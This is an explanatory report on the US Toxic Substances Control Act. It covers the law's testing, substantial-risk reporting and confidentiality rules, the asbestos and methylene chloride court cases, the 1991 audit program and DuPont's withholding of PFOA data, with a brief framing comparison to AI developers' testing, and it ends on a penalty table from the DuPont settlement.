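# The Toxic Substances Control Act's risk reporting, testing and confidentiality rules, and what they suggest for AI

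## The Toxic Substances Control Act and who holds the evidence of harm

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is the main United States law on industrial chemicals. President Gerald Ford signed it in October 1976, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers it. It covers substances that companies make, import, process and use, such as solvents, flame retardants and plastic additives. Pesticides, drugs, food and cosmetics fall under other laws. Companies must report evidence that a chemical presents a substantial risk, EPA can make them test their chemicals, and companies can ask EPA to keep much of the information they submit confidential. Congress rewrote large parts of TSCA in June 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act (the Lautenberg Act).

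The company that makes a chemical is usually the first to learn what it does to people, because its workers breathe it, its toxicologists test it on rats, and its customers report problems. It also has the least to gain from telling anyone. Publishing a finding of harm can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost sales, while the benefit goes to workers and neighbours, who pay nothing for the information, and to competitors that make the same substance and get the toxicology free. Because nobody can demand the results of a study that was never run, a company that expects only trouble from a bad result also has a reason not to test at all.

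An agency cannot easily gather the missing evidence itself, because it has neither the plant records nor the money to test thousands of substances. Congress therefore declared in the Act's opening statement of policy that manufacturers and processors should be responsible for developing data on their chemicals' effects. A few later sections determine how far EPA can enforce this responsibility. Developers of advanced AI models are in a comparable position, since they run most of the tests on their own systems and keep the results. People drafting reporting duties for AI are therefore interested in TSCA's fifty years of practice.

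### The working parts

Section 4 lets EPA require companies to test a chemical at their own expense when the existing information is insufficient. EPA can do this by regulation or, since 2016, by order.

Section 5 covers new chemicals, those not on the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of substances in US commerce. A company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts production. The notice must include any health data the company already has, but the Act sets no minimum set of tests, so a company with no data can file a notice without any. Until 2016, the company could start production when the review period ended, even if EPA had done nothing. Since then, the Lautenberg Act has required EPA to make a finding on every notice. If EPA finds that a substance may present an unreasonable risk, it issues an order restricting the chemical. It generally follows the order with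 a "significant new use" rule, which requires any other company to notify EPA 90 days before putting the chemical to a use the rule designates.

That is a lot of work for a small program, and EPA is behind. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) put the backlog of section 5 submissions at 571 on 1 June 2026, and counted only 13 findings that year that a new substance or use was not likely to present an unreasonable risk. In all the other reviews it had completed, EPA found that the substance or use may present such a risk.

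Section 6 governs chemicals already on the market. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) explains that EPA picks "high-priority" substances, evaluates the risk of each and, if it finds an unreasonable risk, must impose restrictions "to the extent necessary" to remove it. The restrictions range from warning labels to outright bans. EPA must issue a final rule within two years of the risk evaluation but often misses this deadline. For example, it finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 and proposed a rule only four years later.

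Section 8 sets out the reporting duties. EPA can use it to collect production and exposure data or to call in unpublished studies, and section 8(e) requires companies to send in evidence of substantial risk without waiting for a request. The rule on PFAS, a large family of very durable fluorinated chemicals, shows how much the reporting that EPA must request depends on the agency's persistence. In October 2023 EPA ordered anyone who had made or imported PFAS between 2011 and 2022 to report volumes, uses, health effects, worker exposure and disposal. According to the National Law Review's *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*, the rule would cost companies nearly a billion dollars, and two successive administrations have postponed the reporting period, which was to open in November 2024. It is now due to open by 31 January 2027, though a further delay looks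 likely, and EPA has proposed exemptions that would cut the estimated burden by 3.4 million hours.

Section 14 sets out what EPA must keep from the public. Its scope comes from a Freedom of Information Act exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that a company supplies to the government. Together these are called confidential business information (CBI). A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Act largely excludes health and safety studies from confidentiality. A health and safety study is any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, including the underlying data, epidemiology and measurements of workers' exposure.

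Suppose a company sends EPA a cancer study on a plastics additive. The plant's reactor temperature may be a trade secret and its yearly output may be confidential business information, but EPA can release the tumour counts because they are part of a health and safety study. The additive's name is a harder case, because competitors may learn something from it, but without it the tumour counts are of little use to anyone outside the agency.

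### Sixty-two thousand chemicals and one asbestos rule

The 1976 Act treated old and new chemicals very differently. EPA's first Inventory, compiled at the end of the 1970s, listed about 62,000 substances already in commerce, and all of them could stay on the market without review. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, but for these chemicals EPA had to show that a substance was dangerous, and in most cases the makers had whatever evidence there was.

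EPA tried this out on asbestos. There was no serious dispute that asbestos causes cancer, and in 1989, after ten years of work, EPA issued a section 6 rule that would have banned most products containing it, in stages. The agency estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

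The judges did not doubt that asbestos was harmful, but they objected to how EPA had justified the ban. Section 6 then required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would give adequate protection. The court interpreted this to mean that EPA had to show why each milder option fell short before it could impose a ban, which it had not done. EPA had also not properly examined the dangers of likely substitutes, and for some products, such as asbestos pipe and shingles, the court thought the cost per life saved was far too high. The Act also required EPA to support its rules with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most regulations.

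After ten years of work on asbestos failed to satisfy section 6, it was hard to see how a rule on any other chemical could. Latham & Watkins write that the decision led EPA to put section 6 low among its tools for existing chemicals. EPA did not complete another ban under its general section 6 power until 2019, after Congress had changed the law. That ban covered the solvent methylene chloride in consumer paint removers. The ruling also worsened the information problem, because to estimate the cost of every intermediate option for every use of a chemical, EPA would have needed to know how factories used it, what exposures resulted and what the alternatives cost. Companies had most of that information.

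Pressure for reform came from several sides. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, added EPA's handling of toxic chemicals to its list of high-risk government programs. States had begun to restrict chemicals themselves, so manufacturers faced different rules in different states. Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, had introduced reform bills since 2005, and shortly before his death in 2013 he agreed on a joint bill with the Republican David Vitter of Louisiana. In the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026), Karyn Schmidt, a lawyer who has also worked for trade associations, recalls that industry wanted a predictable and credible federal system, advocacy groups wanted transparency, unions wanted worker safety, and animal-rights groups wanted a move away from animal testing. Industry also got provisions under which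 some federal decisions override state restrictions. The House passed the final text by 403 votes to 12, the Senate passed it by voice vote, and President Barack Obama signed it on 22 June 2016.

The Lautenberg Act removed the "least burdensome" language. It required EPA to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule and to judge whether their risks are unreasonable without considering cost. EPA now considers cost only when choosing restrictions. The act also let EPA order tests directly, tightened the rules on confidentiality claims and allowed the agency to charge companies fees of up to 25% of the program's yearly costs or $25 million, whichever is lower. Congress kept the "substantial evidence" standard.

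### Where the law stands in December 2026

That standard decided the most important TSCA case of 2026. Two years earlier, EPA had issued a broader rule on methylene chloride that banned all consumer uses and most industrial ones, and set strict exposure limits for the 13 uses that could continue. On 15 September 2026, a unanimous Fifth Circuit panel vacated the rule and the risk determination it was based on in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*.

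The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* gives the fullest short account of the opinion. In 2020 EPA examined 53 uses of the solvent individually and found 47 of them unreasonably risky. In 2022 it replaced those findings with a single judgment on the "whole chemical" and stopped assuming that workers wear adequate protective equipment. The court held both changes unlawful. It read the Act as requiring a separate finding for each use and as barring EPA from disregarding protective equipment when substantial evidence in the record shows that workers use it. The panel added that TSCA does not aim at zero risk. It criticised EPA for basing each of its exposure limits on one study despite contradictory research, and it held that a near-total ban needs substantial evidence that a ban is necessary.

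The ruling bears most closely on who holds the evidence in its treatment of protective equipment. A plant's owner knows whether the workers there wear respirators, and EPA mostly does not. In this case, commenters on the 2020 draft had supplied evidence of adequate use, and the court held EPA to it. Companies have strong reason to volunteer such data and very little reason to volunteer unfavourable data, so an agency that must build its case on the record has to obtain the unfavourable data itself, through sections 4 and 8. Bergeson (2026) concludes in *The East Fork Decision* that EPA cannot diminish or dismiss information in the record without robust justification.

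The standard can also favor stricter regulation. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent back EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated. Still, *East Fork* has the wider reach. In the National Law Review, Bergeson's firm, Bergeson & Campbell, which advises chemical companies, called it the most influential TSCA precedent since *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. The comparison is fair about the immediate disruption, since EPA may have to reopen other evaluations that used the same method. Section 6 is less certain to fall into another long disuse, because the 2016 deadlines remain and people can sue EPA for missing them, as they already have.

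The losing parties have until 14 December to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, but EPA under President Donald Trump has little reason to do so. It had proposed much the same changes in 2025. On 4 November 2026, it sent the White House budget office a final rule that restores use-by-use findings, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026).

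Congress also considered amending the act in 2026, with a House subcommittee releasing a discussion draft on 15 January and the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee releasing another on 26 February. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, compares the two. The Senate text mostly concerns the review of new chemicals, while the House draft is broader and would substantially change section 6. Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), EPA could consider only hazards and exposures "more likely than not" to result in an unreasonable risk, and its rules would have to minimise a risk as far as "reasonably feasible" rather than eliminate it, as they must now. The first change would matter more here, because EPA would need a fair idea of how likely a harm was before it could include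 that harm in the evaluation meant to establish that likelihood. Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about the House draft at a hearing on 22 January, and by late June no member had introduced either text.

The drafts were urgent because EPA's authority to collect fees was to lapse on 30 September. Congress postponed the larger argument until after the November elections. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September extended the fee authority to 11 December (National Law Review, 2026). On 3 December the deadline was still unresolved, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another stopgap lasting into February or March as the most likely outcome. The September law extended the fee authority by an explicit clause, so its successor will presumably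 need one too.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. According to a post-election analysis in the National Law Review (2026), Congress might renew the fees before then, partly because they bring in revenue, but broader amendments are unlikely. The House draft is unlikely to pass under the new majority. A Democratic rewrite would face Trump's veto and, in the Senate, the 60-vote threshold that most bills must clear. Some environmental groups would prefer to leave the 2016 text alone while the courts interpret it.

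## The duty to report substantial risk under section 8(e)

Section 8(e) is a single sentence that covers anyone who manufactures (or imports), processes or distributes a chemical in commerce and "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They must "immediately inform" EPA's Administrator unless they have "actual knowledge" that the Administrator has already been adequately informed. The duty took effect on 1 January 1977 without EPA issuing a rule.

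Congress adapted the wording from product-safety law. Kahan (1978), in *Reporting Substantial Risks Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act*, traced it to a 1966 law on car defects and to the Consumer Product Safety Act. The car law required a manufacturer to give notice of a defect once it had itself determined that the defect affected safety. The consumer law had a much lower threshold, requiring a report when a defect "could create" a substantial hazard. Section 8(e) falls between them. The information must support the conclusion that a chemical presents a risk, but the company need not have reached that conclusion, and no one need have been harmed.

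The Act defines almost none of these terms. The working definitions come from EPA's *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978), which followed a 1977 proposal and more than a hundred written comments. EPA (2003) issued a revised version after two further rounds of comment. A company that breaches the duty faces civil and possibly criminal penalties, but the guidance itself does not bind companies or the agency, as EPA stated in 2003.

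### Who must report, and when a company knows something

In the guidance, "person" includes individuals, partnerships and corporations, as well as cities, states and federal agencies. Small firms, small volumes, research chemicals and goods made only for export are not exempt from the reporting duty, according to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*.

The duty applies only to those who make, process or distribute chemicals, even if others see the evidence first. According to EPA's question-and-answer page *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, contractors, consultants and independent laboratories do not have to report unless they also fall into one of these groups, but their clients must. A toxicologist at a contract laboratory who finds tumours in a client's rats does not have to tell EPA, though she may do so voluntarily.

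EPA regards any company employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of a finding as personally bound to report it. When it proposed this in 1977, companies objected that it would produce premature reports and set staff against their employers. EPA kept the principle but allowed a company to relieve its employees of the duty by setting up and publicising an internal procedure that tells them what to report, how and to whom, and what the federal penalties are. The company must also promptly tell each employee who reports a finding, in writing, whether it passed the report to EPA. If it did not, it must inform the employee of the right to go to EPA directly, and section 23 of TSCA forbids the company to retaliate.

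Officials who run the company's reporting remain personally liable whatever procedure it adopts. In a company without a procedure, an employee who tells only a supervisor has not met the duty until EPA has the information. Kahan thought the procedures were in the companies' own interest, since management would hear of a problem before EPA began investigating. The written reply probably matters more to the public, because at least one person outside management then knows that the company decided not to report.

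A company "obtains" information when any employee able to understand its importance comes to possess it or know of it. EPA also counts whatever "a prudent person similarly situated" could reasonably be expected to know, so a manager cannot avoid the duty by declining to open a report. But EPA does not expect companies to search for information or make extraordinary efforts to acquire it. Section 8(e) creates no duty to investigate, so a company does not violate it by running no studies.

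EPA also applied the duty to findings made before 1977 if the company was aware of them after the Act took effect. It considered a company aware of an old study if, for example, staff had reviewed it or discussed it in a meeting since then. Many commenters argued that Congress meant to cover only new information. Kahan found nothing in the text or legislative history to support EPA's reading. He still expected the courts to accept it, because they had already applied the car-defect law to vehicles built before that law existed.

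### How much evidence, and of what

EPA's 1977 proposal would have started the reporting period when a company learned something that "may suggest" a substantial risk. Companies objected that the Act says "reasonably supports", and EPA accepted this. But it added that reasonable support is much less than proof and typically comes earlier, and that a company must report at that point without waiting for conclusive results. The evidence should reliably link the effect to the chemical, but it need not establish how large the risk is.

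The guidance sorts evidence by how well it can establish that link. Animal experiments, epidemiological studies and environmental monitoring can each be enough on their own, and companies should report preliminary results from unfinished studies "where appropriate". Companies may weigh a test-tube result against other evidence before deciding whether to report it. EPA allowed this after commenters pointed out that scientists still disagreed about the Ames test, a widely used test for mutations.

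Evidence from uncontrolled settings, such as medical surveys or worker complaints, usually has to show a pattern before it must be reported. Industry objected that chemical workers, like everyone else, develop cancers of uncertain origin. EPA answered that a single case is reportable only if the evidence strongly implicates one chemical or a few. Minor symptoms can count in combination with other evidence. EPA's example is exposed workers who complain of dizziness while early laboratory results show that the chemical disturbs the nervous system.

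A risk is "substantial" if it is "of considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The chemical's benefits and the cost of restricting it do not count. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure EPA wants. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and serious or prolonged incapacity, EPA presumes exposure simply because the chemical is in commerce, so a company cannot argue that its process is sealed or that its customers wear gloves. EPA also says in its FAQ that a company should not base its decision on whether an animal result is relevant to people.

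For less serious effects, exposure matters more. EPA's guide to acute poisoning uses the dose that kills half the animals that swallow it, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Below 50 milligrams, the company should report whatever the exposure. Between 50 and 500, the decision depends on how much contact people have with the chemical, and above 500 the result is not reportable. EPA also considers a change of less than 10% in liver or kidney weight, with no other sign of damage, rarely significant except in studies of developing animals.

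Environmental harm is reportable only if there is some prospect of significant exposure. A chemical that fish concentrate to more than 5,000 times its level in the water is reportable if widespread exposure is possible and the chemical has any non-trivial adverse effect. Contamination of soil or groundwater is reportable if it is widespread and previously unsuspected, the chemical is known to cause serious harm, and significant exposure has happened or probably will. In 2003 EPA said that "known" did not mean conclusively shown, and that it expected no more certainty here than for health effects.

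### The clock, and what EPA already knows

EPA first proposed to interpret "immediately" as within 15 calendar days. In 1978, after companies complained that this was too short for their internal procedures, it allowed 15 working days, or about three weeks. In 2003 it extended the period to 30 calendar days. EPA argued that the change would not reduce the value of the notices, and pointed out that federal paperwork rules generally give people at least 30 days to answer an agency. It acknowledged that section 8(e) would have justified a shorter deadline.

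The extra nine days or so probably matter less than when the period begins. It begins on the day the company obtains the information, which can be months or even years after a spill, as EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting?* (2015) notes.

In an emergency, when contamination seriously threatens people with grave illness or death, or threatens large-scale destruction of wildlife, the company must telephone EPA or the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills, as soon as it knows. Since 2003 it has not had to follow the call with a written report. For other contamination, a company can skip the section 8(e) notice if another federal environmental law already requires it to report the same facts within 90 days. EPA's web pages give different deadlines for reporting contamination that no other law covers. The deadline is 90 days on its reporting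 page but 30 days in its answers to frequent questions and in the 2003 guidance.

Section 8(e) exempts a company from reporting if it actually knows that EPA is already informed, but assuming so is not enough. The guidance also lists kinds of information that companies need not send, so that each company does not have to establish what EPA knows. These include findings taken entirely from scientific journals, databases, EPA reports or the American news media, and results that only confirm a well-established effect. A company that reads about a competitor's study in a newspaper does not have to report it, because EPA expects the report from the company that did the research.

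Industry wanted an exemption from section 8(e) reporting for anything reported to any government body. EPA refused because it could not assume that information filed with a state would reach it, and it accepted state reports only under programs that it oversees. EPA also requires a notice when a company finds a contaminated product, even if the company has told the Consumer Product Safety Commission, because the commission considers only consumers, while EPA also has authority over factory workers and the environment.

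The exception decided a case against Elementis Chromium. In 2002 the company received an epidemiological study linking work with hexavalent chromium, a metal compound long known to cause lung cancer, to higher rates of the disease, and did not send it to EPA. An EPA judge found a violation in November 2013 and set a penalty of about $2.5 million. EPA's Environmental Appeals Board, which hears appeals within the agency, reversed both on 13 March 2015 (Arnold & Porter, 2015). The board ruled this way because EPA already knew that a lower cumulative dose could cause lung cancer, according to Bloomberg Law's *$2.57 Million Elementis Penalty Reversed In Decision on Hexavalent Chromium Study* (2015).

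The ruling gave the non-binding guidance more force than its wording suggests. The board relied on the agency's own guidance to find the study exempt, according to Gravel2Gavel's *EAB Issues Significant Decision re Statute of Limitations and EPA Policy Statements*. EPA could not tell companies that it had enough information of a certain kind and then fine one of them for withholding it. The board also distinguished between whether an effect exists and how large it is, writing that treating a dose-response relationship as an adverse effect "disregards decades of EPA risk assessment practice" (opinion archived by EPA, 2017).

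Under the ruling, a company can withhold a study like Elementis's, which concerned modern plants, if EPA already knows that the chemical causes the disease at a lower dose. This leaves a gap in what EPA learns, because a regulator setting an exposure limit needs to know how much cancer each dose causes. Arnold & Porter still warned companies not to take much comfort from the decision, because the board rejected Elementis's argument that the study as a whole was not the kind of information the duty covers. The board also held that failure to report is a continuing violation, so the time limit on penalties had not expired more than a decade after the study.

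### A rat study and a blood test

Suppose a company makes an additive and sells it to a few dozen plastics factories. It pays an outside laboratory to feed the additive to pregnant rats at three doses. On Monday 1 March 2027 the laboratory e-mails interim results to the company's toxicologist. Pups in the two higher-dose groups have cleft palates significantly more often than pups in the untreated group. The mothers in those two groups also lost weight. The laboratory has not finished examining the animals.

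The company has a duty to report because it makes and sells the additive, and this would be true even if it had four employees or exported everything. The laboratory has no duty to report. The company obtained the information on 1 March, because the e-mail went to its toxicologist, who can appreciate what the malformed pups mean. If the e-mail had gone to a purchasing clerk who filed it unread, the date would be open to argument, but a prudent company reads the studies it has paid for. Since 2003 the guidance has also made companies responsible for learning what their "agents" have obtained, so it would be risky for the company to try to delay the reporting deadline by asking the laboratory to hold back its results.

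According to EPA's published answers, preliminary animal results count even if the study is unfinished, and a significant increase in developmental harm is reportable regardless of how sick the mothers were. EPA also says the company should not judge whether the rat results are relevant to humans before reporting them. For birth defects, EPA presumes exposure, even if hardly anyone touches the additive. The comparison with untreated rats links the defects to the additive, so the results reasonably support the conclusion that it presents a substantial risk.

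The company then checks whether EPA already knows. If a journal had reported the same defects in rats at similar doses, the company could treat its own results as confirmation and not report them. Suppose it finds only one old paper, which reported cleft palates at ten times the dose. EPA tells companies to consider reporting harm at doses below those previously reported, so the old paper does not excuse the company from reporting. In Elementis, by contrast, EPA's earlier knowledge concerned a lower dose. EPA must therefore receive the company's notice by 31 March. Under the 1978 guidance, the deadline would have been 22 March.

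Alarmed by the results, the company's doctor tests 20 workers and learns on 15 March that 14 have the additive in their blood. A month earlier this finding would probably not have been reportable, because nobody had evidence that the additive did serious harm. Now it shows exposure to a chemical that appears to cause birth defects, and EPA's answers list blood monitoring as an example of reportable exposure data. The company could leave the finding out only if it matched levels EPA already knew of, such as those in the national health survey that measures chemicals in Americans' blood. The blood results are due separately by 14 April, but including them in the March notice would be simpler. If the company had tested the workers a year earlier and filed the results away, the rat study would have given it reason to report those too. EPA's best-known enforcement case under section 8(e), against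 DuPont, arose from comparable findings.

The notice identifies the additive, describes the effects and gives the source of the evidence. Companies have often asked EPA to keep the chemical's name confidential. The company does not have to assess the risk, and EPA estimated in 2003 that an average first notice took 27 hours to prepare. The company does not have to telephone EPA either, because neither finding is an emergency. When the laboratory delivers its final report, the company has another 30 days to send EPA any significant new information. Meanwhile, the toxicologist, who reported the results through the company's procedure, should receive a written answer saying whether the company filed. If it did not, she can send the results to EPA herself.

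### The cost of guessing wrong

Birth defects are easy to classify because they are on EPA's list of the gravest effects, but much of what companies learn about their chemicals is harder to classify. In 1978 Kahan called section 8(e) broadly and vaguely drafted and complained that EPA had interpreted it using more vague terms, such as "non-trivial adverse effect" and "relatively serious impairment of normal activities". He observed that scientists disagree about which effects are trivial. Still, he thought EPA had made a fairly good attempt at setting objective criteria for a decision that must depend on the facts of each case.

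The part of EPA's guidance on environmental contamination caused the most trouble. Companies had so many questions about it that EPA suspended it in June 1991, and no replacement took effect until June 2003. For those twelve years, companies still had to report substantial risks from contamination, without a current EPA explanation of which contamination counted. When EPA proposed new wording in 1993, 49 companies and trade associations sent comments. They asked for "bright lines" and a decision tree.

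EPA does not require reports of contamination at or below certain official limits, such as those for drinking water. It promised to publish questions and answers within months of the 2003 guidance, but the first set came out in January 2005. EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, a 2013 paperwork filing, acknowledges that this set contained only a few of the items that industry representatives had drafted with EPA's participation.

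Companies fear being penalized in hindsight for not reporting. In 1978 a violation could cost $25,000 for every day without a report, and a knowing or wilful one could bring up to a year in prison. Kahan warned that if a company scientist's internal memo described a risk as substantial, EPA could use it as evidence that the company should have reported earlier. He advised companies in doubt to report anyway, with a disclaimer that the notice did not admit any substantial risk. Some already did this, including the pesticide maker Velsicol, which attached a similar statement to its many notices. One of these notices concerned an allergic reaction in a single worker, and EPA decided that the case needed no action.

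Companies can also send EPA a voluntary "For Your Information" submission. EPA created this category for those not subject to the duty, such as unions, universities, public interest groups and private citizens, and has received these submissions since 1977. Manufacturers also use it when they are unsure whether their evidence amounts to substantial risk. EPA has probably received information this way that section 8(e), read strictly, would not have required. A company can also use the category to inform the agency without conceding that it had to. However, a company with results like the rat study's would be unwise to submit them as voluntary.

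The opposite worry is that a vague standard lets companies withhold information. Congress wrote section 8(e) partly because it believed that industry had withheld information that would have revealed hazards much earlier. Yet the company is the first to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to report, and Kahan noted that it might rather risk the penalty than face the consequences of a notice. EPA received thousands of notices through the audit program it launched in 1991 to collect overdue information, so some companies clearly had not reported when they should have.

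Companies have reported both too much and too little, according to EHS Daily Advisor, which attributes the mistakes mainly to confusion over "substantial risk" and "actual knowledge". More numerical thresholds would reduce the confusion, but they would also give companies a safe reason not to report results just below them. EPA's presumption of exposure for the most serious effects is a better solution where it applies, because companies don't have to judge exposure, which is the judgement they could most easily make in their own favour. They must still judge exposure for moderate toxicity and contamination.

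Very few rulings have clarified the standard. The 2015 Elementis decision came 38 years after the duty took effect, and the National Law Review described it as perhaps the first to examine liability under section 8(e) at such length. No outsider routinely checks companies' decisions not to report, and EPA can penalise a company for withholding a study only if it learns that the study exists.

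## How the reporting duty was enforced: the 1991 audit program, DuPont and 3M

By 1990 EPA believed that some companies were withholding studies they should have reported. Its recent enforcement cases suggested that companies were playing down serious effects by weighing them against everything else they knew about the chemical. Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of section 8(e), and that penalties were now high enough to discourage them from searching old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation, but it addressed the penalties in 1991 with a one-time offer to companies willing to search their records, the *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program*.

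### Old studies at a fixed price

A company that joined had to search its files, decide under the 1978 guidance which studies it should have reported, and hand those over within about six months. It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In exchange, EPA dropped all other civil claims over those studies. The company gave up its right to a hearing and accepted that each study it submitted was a violation that EPA could count against it if it broke section 8(e) again. EPA kept the right to prosecute over a study that a company wrongly left out, and warned that it would pursue violations by companies that did not join. It soon allowed extensions for companies with many records but urged them to send in studies as they found them.

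These penalties were very low. At the maximum of $25,000 a day, a company that had withheld a rat study for ten years faced, in theory, about $91 million. Under the program it paid $6,000, less than a quarter of one day's maximum. The cap helped the worst offenders most, since a company reached it with its 167th animal study and paid nothing for any after that. The cap makes sense as a way to get the documents, because the companies with the most to hand over have the least reason to stop, but it makes much less sense as punishment.

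EPA noted years later that several companies paid the full $1 million. A company could reach it only by submitting at least 67 studies, or at least 167 if none of them concerned people. EPA has received over 20,000 substantial-risk submissions of all kinds since 1977, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. The duty had been in force for only 14 years when the program began, so occasional misjudgement does not explain how many studies these companies had failed to report.

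It is harder to say how far this was true of the whole industry. At $6,000 a study, a cautious company had good reason to submit doubtful studies too, and some of those submitted were probably never reportable. But companies searched and sorted their own files, so a study that a company misjudged or overlooked stayed there, as happened at DuPont.

The program also left out contamination of water, soil and air. EPA had suspended its guidance on contamination, so in September 1991 it postponed that part of the audit until six months after it issued new guidance. In 1996, with no new guidance yet issued, it dropped that part and promised participants that it would not seek section 8(e) penalties over contamination data older than the new guidance, which eventually came out in 2003. DuPont later used this promise in its defence.

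### What DuPont knew about PFOA

PFOA, also called C8, is a detergent-like chemical that DuPont began using in 1951 to make Teflon and related products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. It does not occur in nature, and EPA estimated in 2005 that the human body takes more than four years to eliminate half of the PFOA it contains.

In 1981 DuPont knew of a 3M study in which PFOA killed some newborn rats and caused eye and facial defects. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*, DuPont moved female employees out of the areas where it used the chemical and told them to consult doctors before becoming pregnant. It found PFOA in the blood of women who worked there and of at least one fetus. EPA officials said that DuPont had also found it in a two-year-old child. EPA already had evidence from laboratory animals that PFOA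 passes from mother to fetus, but DuPont's findings were the first direct evidence in people. DuPont had the results by 15 June 1981, so its notice was due in early July under the guidance then in force, but it did not send one.

DuPont was also testing drinking water near the plant. EPA alleged that the company had collected samples since 1984 and that one well contained 3.9 parts per billion of PFOA. In June 1991 DuPont set its own limit of 1 part per billion for the community's drinking water, though it later maintained that the limit was provisional until February 1992. Also in June 1991, it detected PFOA in a new well at Lubeck, less than three miles from the plant. By EPA's account, DuPont began reviewing its water data on 26 June to decide whether it had to report them, and concluded that it did not. The contaminated supply served about 30,000 people.

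On 5 July 1991, nine days after that review began, DuPont joined the audit program. The postponement covered its water data but not the blood results from 1981, which were the kind of human evidence EPA was asking for. DuPont could have settled that violation for $15,000, but it still did not hand over the results.

In May 1997 EPA told DuPont to supply the "known toxicological information" about PFOA, as the plant's hazardous waste permit entitled it to do. This was a more or less direct request for the blood results, but DuPont left them out when it replied a month later.

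EPA learned of DuPont's findings from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who represented residents of West Virginia and Ohio in a class action over PFOA in their drinking water. He obtained DuPont's internal documents through the case and sent copies to EPA on 6 March 2001. The agency took more than three years to act. In 2003 the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, petitioned it to investigate. On 8 July 2004 EPA filed a complaint alleging that DuPont had failed to report the blood results and the contaminated water, and had broken the terms of its waste permit.

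Within a month of that complaint, DuPont received blood tests on twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an average of about 5 in the general population. DuPont again missed the 30-day deadline for reporting the results, and Bilott again sent them to EPA. The agency filed a second complaint on 6 December 2004, according to EPA's *2004 Complaints and 2005 Prehearing Exchange for E.I. DuPont de Nemours*.

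During the settlement talks, DuPont delivered 41 boxes of documents on PFOA but denied that section 8(e) required it to. EPA already had most of the contents, but it found three rat studies from 1997 that it had never seen. DuPont also supplied blood results from ten more neighbours of the plant. EPA counted the three studies and the blood results as four more violations, bringing the total to eight, seven of them under section 8(e).

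### DuPont's defence

DuPont's general counsel said that the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA. The company argued that the 1981 blood results did not establish a substantial risk because they merely confirmed similar animal data it had already sent EPA. It also pointed out that nobody had shown that PFOA had harmed anyone in fifty years of use. EPA's draft risk assessment of January 2005 had found no notable health effects among exposed workers, though it linked the chemical to cancers and underweight newborns in animals.

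The argument about confirmation is weak, because nobody had established that PFOA passes from mother to fetus in humans, and the duty to report applies before harm is proven. DuPont also moved women away from the chemical in 1981, evidently because it thought the risk to their children deserved attention.

DuPont had a much better defence on the drinking water. It said that EPA's 1996 promise covered all contamination data from before 2003, including DuPont's. EPA replied that the promise did not cover data that companies obtained between 1991 and 1996, when the statutory duty still applied. The administrative judge, Gunning, refused to decide the point without a hearing and wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of how the agreements fitted together. EPA had created much of this difficulty by running an amnesty while it was rewriting the rules on what companies had to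 report.

### From $184 million to $10.25 million

The maximum possible penalty for not reporting the 1981 blood results was $183,837,500. EPA counted the violation from 15 June 1981, when DuPont had the results, to 6 March 2001, when EPA received them from Bilott. The maximum was $25,000 a day until 30 January 1997, which gives $142,725,000 for 5,709 days. An inflation adjustment then raised it to $27,500 a day, which gives $41,112,500 for the remaining 1,495 days. Adding the contaminated water and the unanswered permit request at the same daily rates brings the total to about $313 million, the maximum that the Los Angeles Times reported.

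EPA settled for far less. Granta Nakayama, EPA's head of enforcement, asked the agency's Environmental Appeals Board to approve a $10.25 million penalty, with another $6.25 million for environmental projects, in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005). His memo is unusually frank about what could have gone wrong in court.

One problem was the daily rate. EPA's penalty policy reserves the full daily maximum for failures that directly disrupt the agency's ability to deal with a serious danger, and generally divides it by 30 for other failures to report. DuPont was ready to argue that the blood results were not important enough for the full rate, and no judge had ever imposed that rate under section 8(e). The other problem was that federal law generally gives an agency five years to seek a civil penalty. EPA considered each day without a report part of a continuing violation,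 but a judge might have counted only the days in the five years before the complaint, or decided that the time limit had run out long ago.

| If the judge had accepted | Penalty for the 1981 blood results |
|---|---|
| Every day, at the full daily maximum | $183,837,500 |
| Only the last five years, at the full maximum | $16,582,500 |
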